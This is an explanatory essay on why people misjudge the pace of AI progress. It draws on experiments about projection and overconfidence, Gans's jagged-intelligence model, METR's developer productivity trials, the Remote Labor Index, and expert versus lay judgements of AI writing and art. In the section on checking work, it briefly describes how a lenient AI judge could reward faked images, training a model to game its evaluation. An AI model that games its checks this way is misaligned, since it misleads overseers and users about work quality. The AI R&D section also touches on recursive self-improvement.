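To generalise from the tasks they have seen, people need some idea of which tasks are harder. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people base that idea on what humans find hard. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% of the same problems correctly, against 67% for people, but its success was unrelated to human difficulty, and it missed some problems that nearly everybody could do.

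Participants, however, expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people had failed. When the share of people who had failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of a random person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance by 3.2. They evidently understood that ChatGPT was different from a person, but they corrected for the difference only about half as much as they should have.

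How hard a task is for humans also affects what people infer from an AI's result on it. A teacher learns more about a pupil from a failure at 7 + 5 than from a failure at calculus, because almost everyone who can do calculus can add. Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants reasoned about ChatGPT in the same way. They lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

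Someone who reasons like this will tend to use AI for everything or for nothing. If they see AI beat people at hard tasks, they conclude that it is very able and expect it to beat people at easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove this in a simplified model of an employer who must assign an easy task and a hard one. They then tested it in an experiment with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. At the end they chose a solver for ten more problems of each kind.

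The best plan is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which yields an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% found the best plan. When the researchers described it as a black box, 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best plan. Those who used the AI for everything had just spent 60 rounds collecting evidence against doing so. However, the two groups had only 59 and 58 people, and the researchers chose the success rates to make this mistake as tempting as possible, so the 34% figure is not an estimate of how many people make it in ordinary life.

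Projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions from parents, and it sometimes picks an answer to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real failures of this kind. Some parents saw near misses, comparable to advice on where in the car to fit a child seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were just as useless but much stranger, comparable to a recommendation of baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw near misses chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange answers. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, or about 15 people and 6 people.

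This finding does not fit well with the diagram experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in which failures on easy diagrams did not lower people's bids for an AI tool significantly more than failures on hard ones. One possible reason is that an absurd answer to a plain question is more striking than a flaw in a simple diagram. The effect may also be weaker than the mathematics experiment suggests. Until someone runs both designs with a current model, it is safer to say that people sometimes judge AI by how hard a task is for humans than to say that they always do.

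People also use their own choices to predict what an AI will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 Americans first made choices about money and then predicted what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. In one problem they could share 100 tokens with a stranger. On average they gave away 27 and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people did than to what GPT-4o did.

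Participants' predictions also followed their own tastes. A participant who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. To check that participants were not just repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues included a sharing problem that participants had not faced themselves, and generous people still expected more generosity from the chatbot. In a second experiment in September 2025, 300 other participants predicted the choices of fellow participants and relied on their own choices about as much.

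These were questions of taste, with no correct answer, so the result may not extend to judgements of ability. If it does, it weakens the case that task mix skews people's judgement of AI. A programmer and an editor who had seen the same AI output might still disagree about what AI can do, because each would start from what they find natural or hard.

### Practice with and without a score

In the trivia experiment, people partly corrected such errors as they used AI more. Participants who saw true scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people, and their estimates varied less across topics than the true scores did.

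But they saw the true score after every set, which almost nobody does at work. Without that feedback, practice seems to help much less. A study by He and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better, or relied less on their own choices when predicting.

In one recent set of experiments, practice made people's judgement worse. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not distinguishable from zero. The first group's predictions for working alone were nearly right. They predicted 43 seconds per task with the chatbot,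 but the tasks took 86, largely because they had overlooked the time needed to write a prompt and read the reply. The easier half of the tasks took ten seconds longer with the chatbot than without it.

Yu and colleagues then made some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two tasks alone. When both groups could choose whether to use the chatbot on two further easy tasks, those who had started with it used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. Those who had started with the chatbot were also more convinced that it was faster.

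The hot stove effect, described earlier, leaves people who give up on a tool with too low an opinion of it. Yu and colleagues found something like the reverse in people who had just used one. If both effects operate in ordinary life, users' and non-users' opinions of AI will diverge even when it performs the same for everyone, and this would look just like a disagreement caused by different tasks. The experiment lasted only minutes, though, and used trivial tasks, where lost time is harder to notice than an afternoon lost to an AI's mistake.

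### Gans's model of uneven reliability

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how a user could avoid all these errors, know exactly how good a model is on average, and still be misled about their own tasks.

The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may have very different answers. The AI knows the correct answer at certain points, which are scattered at random with an average density of λ. Between two known points it fills in the answers with a straight line. For a task at x, between known points at l and r, the expected squared error is:

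σ² = (x − l)(r − x) / (r − l)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6.

The average error that users meet is 1/(3λ), double the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap length of 1/λ. Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so a task picked at random is more likely to lie in a long gap, and the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ.

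Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, for an average of 5 metres. A person crossing it spends a fifth of the walk on short spans and four fifths on long ones, so over the walk, the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends four fifths of the time on the long ones. Similarly, a larger model makes smaller errors everywhere, but its reliability stays just as uneven in relative terms.

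That last result follows from the assumption that new knowledge is added at random. AI companies train their systems to fix particular weaknesses and serve particular markets, so real AI systems need not stay equally uneven. The doubling also depends on the benchmark used for comparison. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would understate users' errors by half, but one that sampled tasks from users' actual work would measure them correctly. So the model does not prove that published benchmarks understate users' errors by half.

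This analysis is more useful for understanding whether people notice progress. A user gains 1 − σ²/q from using AI on a task, where q is the error they can tolerate, and gains nothing from doing the task without it. Users who cannot tell where the AI is reliable must use it for all their tasks or none. They adopt it only if the average gain is positive, which requires R = 3λq to be at least 1. Their average gain is then 1 − 1/R. Below that threshold it is zero, because they don't use the AI.

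In this example, two people have the same tasks and the same model, but one is strict and tolerates only a quarter as much error as the other. Each row doubles the density of the model's knowledge, which halves its average error.

| Average error, compared with the start | Value to the strict user | Value to the tolerant user |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.84 |
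| 12.5% | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The strict user starts at R = 0.4 and the tolerant one at R = 1.6. Between the first two rows, the tolerant user sees a large improvement and the strict user sees none. Over the last step, the strict user gains 0.31 and the tolerant user 0.08. As with the usability threshold, their disagreement about pace comes entirely from how much error they tolerate, because in the model everyone's tasks are spread evenly along the line.

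Gans suggests an extension in which knowledge is denser in some places than in others. This would account for task mix, because programmers would work where the known points are close together and other people would work in the gaps. A user who could see how reliable the model was at each task would not face the threshold, because they could use it for the safe tasks from the start and benefit from every improvement. But learning which tasks are safe takes experience, and Gans shows that it can be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

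### From a level to a pace

These experiments all concern how good people think AI is at one moment. No participant was asked how fast AI was improving or shown the same kind of AI at two dates.

Someone who overrates AI by the same amount at two dates will still judge its pace of progress correctly, because the errors cancel. People's overly generous assumptions about what a chatbot can do could be a stable error of this kind.

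Generalising from one's own tasks can distort the pace, but how much depends on the strength of the habit. In the invented example from the start, AI gained 40 points in coding, 5 in writing and 10 in image editing, with equal weight on each. Suppose that a programmer sees only the coding, and assumes that each of the other two has gained a fraction g as much. The programmer's estimate of the general pace is:

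(40 + 40g + 40g) / 3 = 13.3 + 26.7g

The true figure is 18.3. A programmer who generalises fully from coding (g = 1) estimates 40, more than twice the true figure. One who generalises halfway (g = 0.5) estimates 26.7, and one who assumes that nothing has changed outside coding (g = 0) estimates 13.3, which is too low. The programmer's estimate is correct when g is about 0.19. An editor who sees only the writing estimates between 1.7 and 5, which is always too low.

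So the claim that programmers overrate the general pace of AI depends on g being reasonably large. The experiments give some support for this, since people expect an AI's abilities to go together and lower their estimates of all of them when it disappoints them. But Vafa and colleagues found that most pairs of questions had no influence on each other. If code and prose seem as unrelated to people as sitcoms and arithmetic, an enthusiastic programmer may have no view of AI's prose, rather than an inflated one, and may say "AI" when they mean coding agents. The claim about editors is more secure, since it holds for any g from 0 to 1.

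Dreyfuss and Raux come closest to studying the pace of progress directly, in a theoretical extension where the technology improves over time. In their model, people who judge AI by human difficulty adopt it later than they should, then use it even for tasks that people still do better. Such a person would probably report years of little progress followed by a sudden leap, even though the AI had improved steadily. The gamble experiment by Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez gives the delay some support, because participants kept choosing the safe option after the improving one had overtaken it. However, the experiment did not involve AI or test for the predicted overuse.

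Vafa and colleagues note that people may generalise differently as they get to know AI better, and recommend repeating the data collection over time. A small change to their design would measure g. Participants would see how an older and a newer model handled the same coding tasks, then say how much they think the newer one has improved at writing.

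## Software developers judging their own speed and other people's jobs

Many programmers say that AI has transformed their work, and some predict that it will soon transform everyone else's. Programming may be a poor guide to other jobs. Programmers can also misjudge what AI has done for programming, as a group of very experienced ones did in early 2025.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools from February to June 2025, run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then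 decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means AI saved time. The researchers also paid 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid more for better predictions. The table shows each figure for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

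| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The developers knew roughly which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

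The developers did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken them with AI if they had worked without it, or the reverse. Programmers find out quickly whether their code runs, but that doesn't tell them how much time AI saved or added. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. The people in Yu and colleagues' experiments had overlooked similar overhead on much simpler tasks.

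The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They complained that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to all programming, and think AI may well have saved a lot of time on small new projects even then. A sceptic who concluded that AI slows programmers down in general would have made the same kind of mistake as a programmer who generalises from code to all desk work.

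### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

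METR calls these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

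A hypothetical developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours with AI. The ten tasks take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of a trial of AI, the trial will show no saving.

The trial therefore had a skewed task mix of its own, with too few of the tasks at which AI helps most. METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of tasks and developers are missing. But in the example, a fifth of the tasks account for the entire saving. However, the developer might never have attempted a 20-hour task without AI. In that case AI let them complete an extra task, which may be worth less to them than 18 hours of their time.

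Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

Other figures come from self-reports. In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to VibecodedThis, in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. In an Anthropic report on one of its models, heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. One participant in a discussion on the LessWrong page of a user called wunan did not believe this, because the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed so badly. In May, METR (2026) raised the same objection to a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, and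 also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

People who overestimate how much AI helps them can also miss its later progress. Taken at face value, METR's figures mean that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it in the first trial, and 82 minutes for the returning developers in the second. Someone who believed in early 2025 that the task took 80 minutes with AI, and who later judged the time correctly, would think that AI had not improved. The confidence intervals are too wide to show that this happened.

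### Misjudged tasks and unseen tasks

The developers in the trial misjudged their speed on tasks they had done themselves. A programmer who has never watched AI edit a novel has a different problem, a lack of experience that observing AI's coding accurately would not fix.

The earlier formula for a person's error about pace can include both. As before, wᵢ is task i's share of the person's mix, vᵢ its share of the reference mix, and Δsᵢ the real gain. Let eᵢ be the amount by which the person overestimates the gain on that task. Then:

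error = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) Δsᵢ + Σ wᵢ eᵢ

The part with vᵢ comes from task mix, and the part with eᵢ comes from misjudging the tasks one sees. These two errors can cancel out. The programmer in the invented example at the start overrated the general pace by 11.7 points because of task mix alone. If they had also underestimated every gain they saw by 11.7 points, their estimate of the general pace would have been right by luck.

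Programmers can reduce the misjudgement by timing their work, but however carefully they do it, they will learn nothing about AI's progress at editing.

### Matt Shumer's argument

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay arguing that what had happened to programmers was about to happen to everyone else. It had nearly 50 million views on X when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, replied to it. The argument, which combines Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version for Fortune, with the longer Shumer (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, runs roughly as follows:

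1. AI already does the technical work of programming. Shumer describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product.
2. Programming is typical of desk work. AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work" and improves at everything at the same time.
3. AI can check and correct its own work elsewhere as it does in programming. Shumer never states this premise, but the argument needs it, because the AI in the essay tests each app and fixes it before handing it over.
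4. AI that writes code also helps to build better AI, which speeds up progress in general.
5. Law, finance, medicine, accounting, writing, design and other desk work will therefore go the same way. Shumer cites AI developers who expect this within one to five years.

Marcus objected that Shumer offers no data and gets the facts about reliability wrong. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI now completes complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible.

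METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with any programmer's account of their own speed, since a developer can mistake 119 minutes for 80. But Shumer's claim is mainly about who wrote the app, and a developer is unlikely to be mistaken about that. Shumer also builds new apps, the kind of programming in which Becker and colleagues thought AI might already save a lot of time. His claim that the result is "usually perfect" is weaker, because trying out an app may not reveal the faults that appear once thousands of people use it.

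Shumer's main evidence about law is the account of the managing partner of a large firm, who uses AI for hours every day and says it gets much better every couple of months. This is a single report, and both the partner and Shumer, who chose it, are enthusiastic users.

### Coding compared with other paid work

If AI improves by the same amount at every task, a person's mix of tasks doesn't skew their judgement of its pace. A programmer therefore needs Shumer's second premise to generalise safely from their own work to other jobs.

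Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a good test of how well AI can do other people's jobs. It describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

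When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October, the best agent scored 2.5%. Of the two models Shumer's essay recommended, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2%. Shumer was accepting AI's software without corrections at the time, but the same models failed on more than 95% of these projects, so the premise was already wrong when Shumer wrote it.

The scores have risen quickly since then. The first three in the table come from Scale Labs, and the newest comes from Anthropic's comparisons, as cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

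| Model | Share of projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Better conditions may explain some of the increase, but they can hardly explain all of the rise from 4.2% to 41.3%. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These agents also had more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work.

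The best evidence on Shumer's side is that AI has improved at other desk work since February, when it lagged behind coding. Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro V2 but only 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. Its successor, Fable 5.2, could gain less than one point on the coding benchmark, but it gained 23 points on the Remote Labor Index. Anyone who judged Fable 5.2 by that coding benchmark would have missed a large improvement in other work.

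Hinchcliffe estimates that the score has doubled roughly every three months, but warns that it may not keep doubling because it has a ceiling. One more doubling would take it to about 83%, and a second would exceed 100%. The remaining projects may also be the hardest.

The index also has its own task mix. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service. Every project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas much office work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lacking such knowledge was one of the things that held AI back in METR's first trial. This suggests that the index overstates how well AI can do ordinary jobs. But the index also contains a lot of 3D design, video and audio work, which is less common in offices than text and spreadsheets and may be harder for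 AI. It could therefore understate how well AI can do the work of a lawyer or an accountant.

AI has also done poorly on some strict tests of ordinary office work. Hong found that even the models at the top of Epoch AI's general index fell short of its standard for employees, and the best model on Surge AI's tax work passed only 10.8% of the time. A high general or coding score is a poor guide to whether AI can do a particular job to a professional standard.

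Shumer's longer essay also relies on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which had been doubling every four to seven months. Researchers give a model tasks that take people different amounts of time, then find the longest ones it can reliably complete. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that this holds in coding but not in the Remote Labor Index, where models succeeded at long projects about as often as at short ones, or slightly more often. AI still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but it took minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. So a programmer can't use how soon AI managed a week of coding to predict when it will manage an architect's week-long project.

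### Checking work outside programming

Some other desk work is easy to check. An accountant can check that a balance sheet balances, and a lawyer can compare a list of clauses with the contract. But checking many of the freelance projects takes almost as much skill as doing them.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%.

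In one project, the client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model. To catch the flaw in the 3D model, a judge has to open the file in the right software and look at its shape, and AI is still weak at operating such software. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. The automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

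Human evaluators may not be fully consistent either. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them, but nearly all the projects failed when the index was new. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that they would agree on borderline work.

However, a judge can be useful without being accurate. The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90). The training method described earlier compares several attempts at one problem and reinforces the better ones, so a judge that was too generous to all of them could still help. The critic agent also improved results, though it was not a perfect judge of quality.

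But ranking whole models correctly is easier than picking the best of several attempts by one model. If the judge also preferred the attempt with the fake picture, training would teach the model to make more fakes. So Shumer's unstated premise holds for some desk work but fails for a lot of it. The recent gains on the Remote Labor Index show that AI can improve at such work anyway, but users will have more trouble telling when its results are good enough.

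### From faster coding to faster AI research

The premise that AI speeds up AI research is much better supported now than when Shumer wrote. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, to study the question. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Their main measurement tracks how fast Anthropic's models improve on a combined index of benchmarks, so it does not depend on programmers' impressions of their own speed.

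Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the main estimate, that would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

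Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even very fast coding speeds up research only as far as the rest of the work allows. If coding takes up a share p of researchers' time and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then:

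overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding takes up half the time in a process, making it ten times faster makes the whole process 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in coding can more than double the overall speed. Readers discussed this kind of limit under a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa of METR about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. One said they could test many more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

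The limit disappears if AI also takes over the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck, and thinks that on a simple extrapolation AI could be fully improving itself within a year. METR's tests of public models partly support this view. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

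Shumer's conclusion also depends on faster research producing faster progress in law, design and medicine. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the estimate applies to more complex work. The achievements that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts first include software migrations, three working electronic devices and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, all of which can be tested.

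The same model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which shows that progress has reached less tidy work. But nobody has shown that faster research caused that progress. Anthropic also sells Cowork, its agent for office work, so it has a direct reason to train its models for such tasks. If that kind of training matters most, other professions may follow programming one at a time, as AI companies find it worthwhile to work on them.

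## Writers, illustrators and their audiences

Illustrators saw rapid AI progress before programmers did. In January 2023, three artists sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney for training on their work without permission. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike that year, and AI was one focus of their negotiations (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*). Karpathy says coding agents only began to work in December 2025.

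Pictures have no tests to pass, so checkable rewards can't explain this early progress. Stable Diffusion learned by removing random noise from existing pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by the user's description.

Image generators could make attractive pictures before they could make accurate ones. A bet made in June 2022 required scenes such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen (2024) found that two leading generators still failed in January 2024, although Chen called one of the inaccurate images beautiful.

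The same task mix can cause opposite errors in different years, because AI has improved rapidly at different kinds of work at different times. Someone who judged AI only by the images it made in 2022 and 2023 would probably have overestimated its progress at desk work as a whole. Judging it the same way in early 2026, they would probably have underestimated that progress, because AI was then improving fastest at code and mathematics.

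### Taste and standards

Even professionals often disagree about which of two pictures is better. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared images from four leading models without knowing which model had made each one. The designers agreed only moderately, about as much as people agree on food or films. They agreed more on typography and accurate layout than on whether the colours were harmonious. They also disagreed about what counted as a serious error. Individual designers found something major that had nothing to do with the brief in anywhere from 3% to 26% of the images.

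Zhu and colleagues tested nine programs that judge images, and none agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' own choices agreed 61% of the time, while a single designer could reach about 74%. A company that trained an image model with such a judge would have only a rough idea of whether designers would like the results.

People also need different things from a draft than from a finished work. A music producer told Anthropic (2025) that they ask chatbots for long lists of word pairings and often find an idea for a song in them. If each of 50 suggestions has a 5% chance of being useful, the chance that at least one is useful is 92%. Raising the 5% to 10% would increase that to just over 99%, so the producer would hardly notice. Someone who wanted to use a single suggestion unchanged would see their success rate double.

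Some faults in AI fiction show only across many stories. Studies reviewed in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that AI stories repeat plot elements from one another, which human stories rarely do. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) traces some of this sameness to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in AI fiction. An editor who reads hundreds of AI stories will notice the sameness, but somebody who reads one a month may not.

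### Expert and general readers of fiction

The most detailed comparison of expert and lay readers is a preregistered experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and 20 sample passages from each author. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one author at a time.

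The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, without being told which was which. Nobody judged their own writing. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
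| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The figures for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each one divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. In a choice between two passages, this is the square of the ordinary odds, so the share choosing AI is:

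share = √OR / (1 + √OR)

The trained writers preferred human writing for quality by less than three to one, although their odds ratio of 0.13 suggests almost eight to one. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, which is the share of pairs in which at least two of the three judges chose it. If each judge independently chooses the human passage 73% of the time, at least two of three will choose it about 82% of the time.

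The trained writers thought less of AI's writing than the general readers did, but they saw a much bigger improvement from prompted to fine-tuned AI. The share choosing AI for quality rose by 31 points among the writers and by 13 among the general readers. If the fine-tuned version had been next year's model, the writers would have reported faster progress. So experts' low ratings at one date are poor evidence that they see slow progress.

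General readers wanted writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed point of view, imagery and what a character might be thinking. One general reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers' agreement about quality was 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers.

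The results for prompted AI come from 2024 models and provide little evidence of what prompting can achieve now. An even older finding is that AI stories passed three to ten times fewer tests of creativity than stories by successful professionals. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with writers, lists their complaints about earlier models, such as clichés, missing subtext and moralising endings. It also notes that newer models seem to write better.

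In a New York Times quiz in March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The similar figure for general readers in their own experiment, 57%, doesn't show that AI writing hadn't improved, because the two tests used different human passages. Claude chose the quiz's human passages, and not all of them were especially good, as the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out.

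Neither test involved a whole novel. The writers in the experiment were also imitating somebody else for $75 a passage, so they may not have done their best work.

### Pictures and poems without labels

In 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked 11,000 people which of 50 pictures were made by AI, and reported the results in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The average participant got 60% right, professional artists got 66%, and professional artists who hated AI art got 68%. One digital artist criticized an AI picture of an ancient gate that the blogger had especially liked, pointing out ornaments that didn't look like anything, arches that trailed off and a structure over one door for no reason. The artist said human artists who don't know what the details should be leave them vague.

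In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2026), 255 people rated drawings based on abstract shapes without knowing who had made them. Visual artists' drawings scored highest, followed by other people's and then those AI made from a basic prompt. When the prompt included a person's idea, AI did about as well as people who weren't artists. The researchers left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, so the results can't show how good a typical AI picture was. The paper is recent, but other models have since overtaken SDXL, the image model it used.

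Artists may also see better results than laypeople do from the same tool. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave 50 professional artists and a matched group of laypeople the same image generator. The artists made more accurate copies of pictures and came up with more varied ideas. So an artist can notice more faults in other people's AI pictures while making better ones themselves.

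People also tend to give humans the credit for AI pictures they like. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the blog test and found that participants thought a human had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while other participants thought so of the same pictures only 55% of the time. The difference was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones. It was no smaller among self-described art experts, although they were better at telling the two apart.

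Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four fifths of them believed a human had made it. They named their favourite after judging whether each picture was made by a human or AI, so they may have chosen from the ones they already thought were made by humans.

This habit could hide progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that people recognise 90% of bad AI pictures as AI but only 20% of good ones. If the share of AI pictures that are good rises from 20% to 50%, the share of good ones among those people recognise rises from about 5% to 18%. People would see a gain of about 13 percentage points instead of 30, because they mistake most of the good pictures for human work.

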